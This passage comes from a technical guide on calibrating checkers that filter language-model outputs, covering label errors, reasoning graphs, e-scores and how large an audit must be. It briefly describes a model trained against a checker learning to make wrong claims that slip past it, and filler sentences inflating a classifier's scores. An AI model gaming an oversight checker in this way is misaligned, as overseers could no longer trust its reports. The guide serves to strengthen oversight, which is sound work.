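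Reweighting is valid only if similar questions still lead to similar errors. This is doubtful for a new model version, so the overseer should recalibrate on the new version's own outputs. Salem and colleagues recommend recalibrating even when a developer only compresses a model by storing its numbers at lower precision.

Rewarding a model during training for passing the checker is a more serious problem, because the model may learn to make wrong claims that the checker misses. A checker that passed 5% of the old model's wrong claims could then pass most of the new model's. The acceptance rate would rise, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

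If the acceptance rate rises while the error rate found by independent experts does not fall, the guarantee may no longer hold. The overseer should keep a second checker and a set of expert labels out of training, and recalibrate the threshold after each round. Each new threshold covers only the model as it was at calibration, so further training against the same checker can break the guarantee again. The learning checker that Balcan and colleagues analyse can handle a model that adapts, but an expert has to reveal the correct answer after each argument.

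### Wrong labels

If a language model labels the calibration set, the guarantee covers only the errors that model detects. Suppose the labelling model misses some of the same errors as the checker, so it catches 90% of all flawed outputs but only half of those that get past the checker. A filter calibrated to a 5% error rate would then have a true error rate of about 10%.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels usually make a filter stricter instead, as in the image-description tests. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the share of questions Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 8.5%. If a filter rejects nearly everything, an overseer should therefore check the labels before blaming the model.

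Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues compared two kinds of automatic labeller in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (September 2026). Some were language models that scored a whole answer against a reference, while others split the answer into claims and checked each one. For the comparison, they took 100 answers to search-engine questions and wrote five versions of each, from a correct paraphrase to one with many planted errors.

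A good labeller's score should fall with every added error, which would give a Kendall rank correlation of −1. The correlations were between −0.70 and −0.86 for the six judges that scored whole answers, and between −0.94 and −0.96 for the three methods that checked answers claim by claim. The method mattered more than the size of the model. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of −0.86 as a judge, but −0.94 when it only split the answer into claims and a small classifier checked them.

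This favours claim-by-claim labelling, but it doesn't give the error rate of any label. A labeller can rank five versions perfectly and still put the boundary between right and wrong in the wrong place. The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, so the models were fairly old. Gharsallah and colleagues cite work showing that adding sentences with no content can raise the scores some specialised classifiers give. A model trained against such a classifier could exploit this.

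The overseer should have experts relabel a random sample of outputs that the filter passed, because the automatic labeller's overall agreement with experts can hide the mistakes that matter. If the labeller catches 80% of the flawed outputs in that sample and rarely flags sound ones, calibrating at 8% gives a true error rate of about 10%. The 80% is an estimate, so a cautious overseer would assume the labeller catches less.

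### Wrong graphs

A bad reasoning graph can break a guarantee, depending on how the overseer labels the calibration data. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used two kinds of label in their work on coherent factuality, which requires every kept claim to follow from the ones before it. For "gold" labels, annotators directly judged each set of claims the filter might keep. For "silver" labels, they judged each claim assuming its premises in the graph were true, and a set counted as sound if it had no wrong claims and, according to the graph, no missing premises.

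With gold labels, the lower bound on the share of sound outputs still holds when the graph is wrong, because the annotators mark badly chosen sets as failures and the threshold becomes stricter. With silver labels, the same fault can go undetected, because a set that lacks a premise counts as complete if the graph also lacks the arrow for that premise.

On competition mathematics, the researchers calibrated with silver labels and tested with gold ones, and the results stayed within the theoretical bounds. On a second dataset, of word problems, they had only silver labels and found some miscalibration, which they thought could come from wrong graphs or the lack of gold labels. Silver labels take less work because an overseer can reuse them when the checker changes, whereas gold labels may not cover the sets a new checker keeps. A reasonable compromise is to calibrate with silver labels and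 check a random sample of the filtered outputs directly.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, treat the arrows as uncertain. Their system for self-correcting scientific text scores how strongly each new claim depends on each earlier one, and draws an arrow if the score is high enough. They state that if the system finds at least a share 1 − ε of the true dependencies, at least (1 − α)(1 − ε) of outputs are sound. With α = 10% and ε = 5%, at least 85.5% of outputs would be sound.

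They don't prove this, and it doesn't hold in general, because the share of arrows a system misses can be smaller than the share of outputs with a missing arrow. The pump graph has ten arrows. If a system misses each one 5% of the time, independently, about 40% of such graphs will lack at least one. A safer calculation uses the share of outputs whose graph lacks at least one needed arrow. If that share is 5% and the filter would fail on at most 10% of outputs with complete graphs, at most 15% fail in total. The overseer can estimate the share by having experts draw the arrows for a sample of outputs, sampling long outputs more heavily.

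Where graphs are unreliable, the overseer can treat every claim as depending on all the earlier ones. This includes every premise as long as each premise appears before the claims that depend on it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that this approach kept fewer claims than model-drawn graphs at most settings on competition mathematics, but did better on the word problems.

### Choosing the error rate after seeing the output

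Suppose an overseer sets α at 10%, sees that a claim would also have passed at 1%, and reports it as certified at 1%. This seems harmless because the same claim passes either way, but it breaks the guarantee. With 199 calibration claims, the p-value of a new wrong claim is equally likely to be 1/200, 2/200 and so on up to 1. If the overseer certifies claims up to 10% and reports each one's own p-value as its error rate, the average of

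(1 if a wrong claim passes, otherwise 0) / reported α

is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 = 3.6 for wrong claims. With α fixed in advance, it is 1. Statisticians call this average the size distortion.

Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, introduce a score that keeps the size distortion at or below 1 however the user chooses α. They apply it to the openings of a solution, each running from the first step to some later one. A checker gives each opening a value f, which is higher when the opening looks sounder. For each of n calibration outputs, fᵢ* is the highest value the checker gave to an opening with an error, or zero if there was none. The e-score of a new opening is

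(f + f₁* + … + fₙ*) / ((n + 1) × f).

The user keeps openings with an e-score of at most α. If the values fᵢ* of 99 calibration outputs add up to 40, an opening with f = 10 has an e-score of 50/(100 × 10) = 0.05.

The proof is short:

1. Take the opening with an error that has the highest value in the new output, and call its value f*. The reciprocal of its e-score is (n + 1) × f* divided by the sum of f* and all the fᵢ*.
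2. If the outputs are exchangeable, each one contributes on average at most 1/(n + 1) of that sum. The reciprocal therefore averages at most 1.
3. The worst α a user could choose is the smallest one that lets an error through, which is this e-score. Even then, the size distortion is the average of the reciprocal, so it is at most 1.

Even when the e-score guarantee holds, outputs reported at α = 1% can be wrong more than 1% of the time. Suppose a user reports α = 1% for a tenth of outputs and 10% for the rest. If the rest never contained errors, the guarantee would allow errors in 10% of the outputs reported at 1%, because 0.1 × 0.10/0.01 = 1. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of task, and it requires exchangeability and correct labels.

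Dhillon and colleagues tested the scores on mathematical solutions in which experts had marked the first wrong step. Size distortion stayed at or below 1 with e-scores but exceeded 1 with p-values unless the user rejected everything. But users who kept α at or below 100% could recover fewer correct openings with e-scores than with p-values. An overseer who can commit to one α in writing before seeing the outputs should do that and use the ordinary method.

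### How many outputs to audit

A random audit can catch any of these failures because it measures the error rate in current outputs without relying on the old calibration set. The overseer draws outputs at random, and experts label them without seeing the checker's scores. If a share r of outputs is flawed, the chance of finding no flaws in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%, an audit of 59 outputs with no errors supports a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 outputs with no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

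An audit that allows a few errors needs more outputs:

| Errors found | Outputs needed for a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

The smallest audit is often a poor choice. A system with a true error rate of 1% would fail the 59-output audit, which allows no errors, 45% of the time, but would pass a 153-output audit that allows three errors about 93% of the time. The overseer must fix the audit's size in advance. Extending the audit to 93 outputs whenever the first 59 contain one error raises the chance of passing a system with a true error rate of 5% from 4.8% to 7.5%.

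Each group that needs its own guarantee needs its own audit, because a random sample of 59 outputs would contain only about 12 from the hard 20% of tasks. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of flawed outputs, 59 clean results support an error rate below 6.25%, and it takes 74 clean results to support a rate below 5%.

What the auditors sample and label depends on the error rate:

| Rate | Random sample | What the auditors label | What counts as an error |
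|---|---|---|---|
| Per-claim error rate | Wrong claims, including those the checker rejected | Claims from unfiltered outputs, until they find enough wrong ones | The checker certified the wrong claim |
| Per-output error rate | All outputs | Every kept claim, or up to the first wrong one | At least one kept claim is wrong |
| Conclusion-level error rate | Accepted conclusions | Every claim in the support set | At least one of those claims is wrong |
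| FDR | All outputs | Every kept claim | No yes-or-no count; average the share wrong |
| FDP exceedance | All outputs | Every kept claim | The share wrong is above the limit |
| False alarm rate | Sound runs | Whether each run is sound | The monitor flagged the sound run |

The per-claim rate can take the most work to check. If 2% of claims are wrong, auditors have to label about 2,950 claims to find 59 wrong ones, and should use only one from each output so that the results are independent. For the conclusion-level rate, they should trace the premises from the text and the sources themselves, since the model's graph may omit one. If the guarantee is about outputs that people can read, the sample should exclude empty ones.

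Finding no wrong claims in 59 outputs also supports an FDR below 5%, because the FDR can't exceed the per-output rate. If the auditors do find wrong claims, the overseer can add a margin of √(ln 20/(2n)) to the average share of wrong claims per output, where n is the number of outputs. With 600 outputs the margin is 5 percentage points, so an average share of 5% supports an FDR of at most 10%.

If an audit fails, the overseer can recalibrate with the new labels, but must then audit the new threshold on a fresh random sample.
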